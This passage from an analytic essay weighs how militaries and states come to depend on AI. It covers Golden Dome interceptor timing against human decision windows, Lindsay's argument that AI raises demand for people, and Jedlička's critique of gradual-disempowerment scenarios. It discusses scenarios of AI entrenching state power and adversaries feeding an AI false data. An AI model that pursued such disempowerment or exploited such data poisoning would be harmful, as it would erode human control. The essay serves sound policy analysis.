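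The third is that a country can reduce what an attacker could destroy. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. A power company that keeps both can survive a failure of its AI defences, even if no human could have stopped the attack. A company that has removed its manual controls to save money depends much more on its AI.

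### Three minutes to stop a missile

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would protect the whole United States. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the first stage will mainly connect and upgrade existing systems. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise "decapitation" strike to kill the country's leaders before they can respond. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet.

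The plan also includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see at that point and has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. But the phase is short. In a 2003 study, the American Physical Society assumed that a solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about 170 seconds. Sensors need roughly 45 of those to detect it and work out where to aim. Suppose a human decision takes *D* seconds and the interceptor then flies at an average of 4 kilometres a second. It can reach a missile no further away than

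4 × (170 − 45 − *D*) kilometres

With no time for a decision, that is 500 kilometres. Each interceptor covers a circle, so halving its reach means that the United States would need four times as many. If 1,000 interceptors were enough with *D* at zero, the numbers would be:

| Time for a human decision | Reach of each interceptor | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 km | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 380 km | about 1,700 |
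| 60 seconds | 260 km | about 3,700 |
| 90 seconds | 140 km | about 12,800 |

The figure of 1,000 is only a starting point for comparison, and a real system could need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The real decision window is also shorter, because an interceptor takes time to accelerate and has to strike before the missile's engines stop. Older liquid-fuel missiles are easier to intercept. If one burns for 240 seconds and the sensors need 65, the original 1,000 interceptors would leave 50 seconds for a decision.

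The time available to a person therefore depends partly on money. Half a minute would require about 70% more interceptors, and a full minute nearly four times as many. In half a minute, an officer could check little more than whether the launch came from a known missile base and whether anyone had announced a test. In January 1995, Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and took several minutes to conclude that it was harmless.

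Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support Golden Dome, write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that there is "no time for a human decision on each shot" when many missiles are in the air. They report that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as a threat grows. People would then make the main decisions in advance, by choosing when to switch the automation on and which launch sites it may treat as hostile.

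This works if a crisis gives some warning. A decapitation strike is meant to give none, so it would arrive while the system was on its peacetime setting. The existing ground-based interceptors can cope with that to some extent, since they hit missiles later in a flight that lasts about half an hour. For interceptors in orbit, a government worried about surprise would have a strong reason to leave the automation on permanently, and the emergency setting could plausibly become the normal one.

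The threat may never go away. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* counts 460 intercontinental missiles in China and 330 in Russia, and cites an American intelligence projection of 50 in North Korea by 2035. Missile defences might increase those numbers. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. Russia might have built them anyway, but if Putin was telling the truth, the defences prompted Russia to build weapons that would still exist if the defences were taken down now.

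Even so, Golden Dome could be easier to give up than its speed suggests. The United States could go back to relying on its threat to retaliate, as it did after closing Safeguard, and Trump's order aims to preserve its ability to retaliate. Interceptors in low orbit last only about five years before they fall back to Earth, so Congress could end that part of the shield by not paying for new ones. It would have a financial reason to do so. El Cronista reports that the programme estimates its own cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, or $60 billion a year.

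There is not yet much reliance to reverse. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reported in August that the companies developing the interceptors had passed the first of four tests. The Pentagon will not decide whether to order production until after the fourth.

### Does military AI need more people?

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that machines can replace people in war to the extent these scenarios require. Today's AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in a photograph. To be useful, it needs plenty of good data and people to judge what to predict and what to do about the answer. Businesses can often supply both, because they do similar things every day under stable rules. Both are harder to supply in war, because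 wars are rare and unlike each other, the enemy hides and lies, and allies disagree about their aims.

An enemy would also adapt. It could feed the AI false data, or fight in places and ways the AI wasn't trained for. Lindsay concludes that as prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more important, so an army that relies more on AI will also rely more on people. If he is right, the chain in *Superintelligence Strategy* stops at its second step, because handing more tasks to AI creates new work for humans.

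Some evidence from 2026 supports Lindsay. Faster software could not have corrected the maps that failed to show the school in Minab, and replacing Claude took engineers months. But Maven reportedly cut the size of a targeting cell about a hundredfold. He might answer that this figure leaves out everyone who builds the software, labels the images and keeps the data flowing.

That answer would save his argument but make it less reassuring. The people who maintain Maven's data may not be able to plot a track or plan a strike by hand, and many of them work for the supplier. An army could therefore employ more people than ever because of AI and still be unable to go back, since none of them would know how to work without it.

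Lindsay's reasoning also gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues. He expects AI to work best where institutions are strong and data is plentiful, conditions that fit a police state better than a battlefield. He names surveillance and censorship as especially promising uses for authoritarian governments. AI might therefore be disappointing in foreign wars and still make it harder for citizens to resist the state.

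### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, in which AI spreads, people lose influence, and AI then spreads further. In real societies, workers also strike, voters change governments, and countries with different laws adopt the same technology at different speeds. Jedlička thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves these mechanisms out and so treats the public as onlookers. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Fear of what AI might become could set off a conflict large enough to change how AI develops before the feared technology arrives.

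Military AI has met resistance of this kind, including the protests at Google over Project Maven, but the Pentagon kept the technology. Much of what people would object to in military AI is also secret, a difficulty that strikers in Hollywood did not face.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Jedlička relies on protest, which they expect AI to weaken, because a government with automated surveillance and police could stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička finds this assumption in their paper underdeveloped, but he doesn't show that it is wrong. He concedes that the Luddites had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

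The disagreement is about timing. A government has to take objections seriously while its soldiers and police are still mostly human, though it may not have to once those forces are largely automated. Jedlička's mechanisms give good reason to doubt that reliance will spread smoothly everywhere, but they don't show that people will resist early enough.

### Is it a loss to rely on something that works?

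One could accept all these predictions and see no harm in them. Nobody wants navies to return to sail, and people in cities don't usually mind depending on electricity. If an AI system protects people better than any crew could, keeping the crew wastes money and may lead to more deaths. By the test proposed earlier, an army that keeps such a system is not locked in.

This is right but incomplete, because the army has to compare the system with a crew again as the threat changes. Once the last practised crew has gone, the army can no longer find out whether the system is still the better choice.

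It is also hard to establish the reliability of a system built for a war that has never happened, because it isn't tested by daily use as a power grid is. Lindsay describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that the programmers could not know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and could not test the software under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Engineers have far better tools now, but they still can't rehearse a full nuclear attack.

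Reliability also means different things to different people. A system that carries out every order perfectly is reliable for the person who gives the orders, but it may be dangerous for everyone else if the orders are illegal.

Keeping some people in practice can be worthwhile even when the automated system is very reliable. The reserve of gunners in the earlier example cost $3 million a year. Suppose they would prevent $300 million of damage if the system failed during an attack. The reserve pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 1% a year. To justify disbanding it, an army would need to know that the chance was lower than that, and past performance can't show this when an enemy is looking for new ways to break the system.
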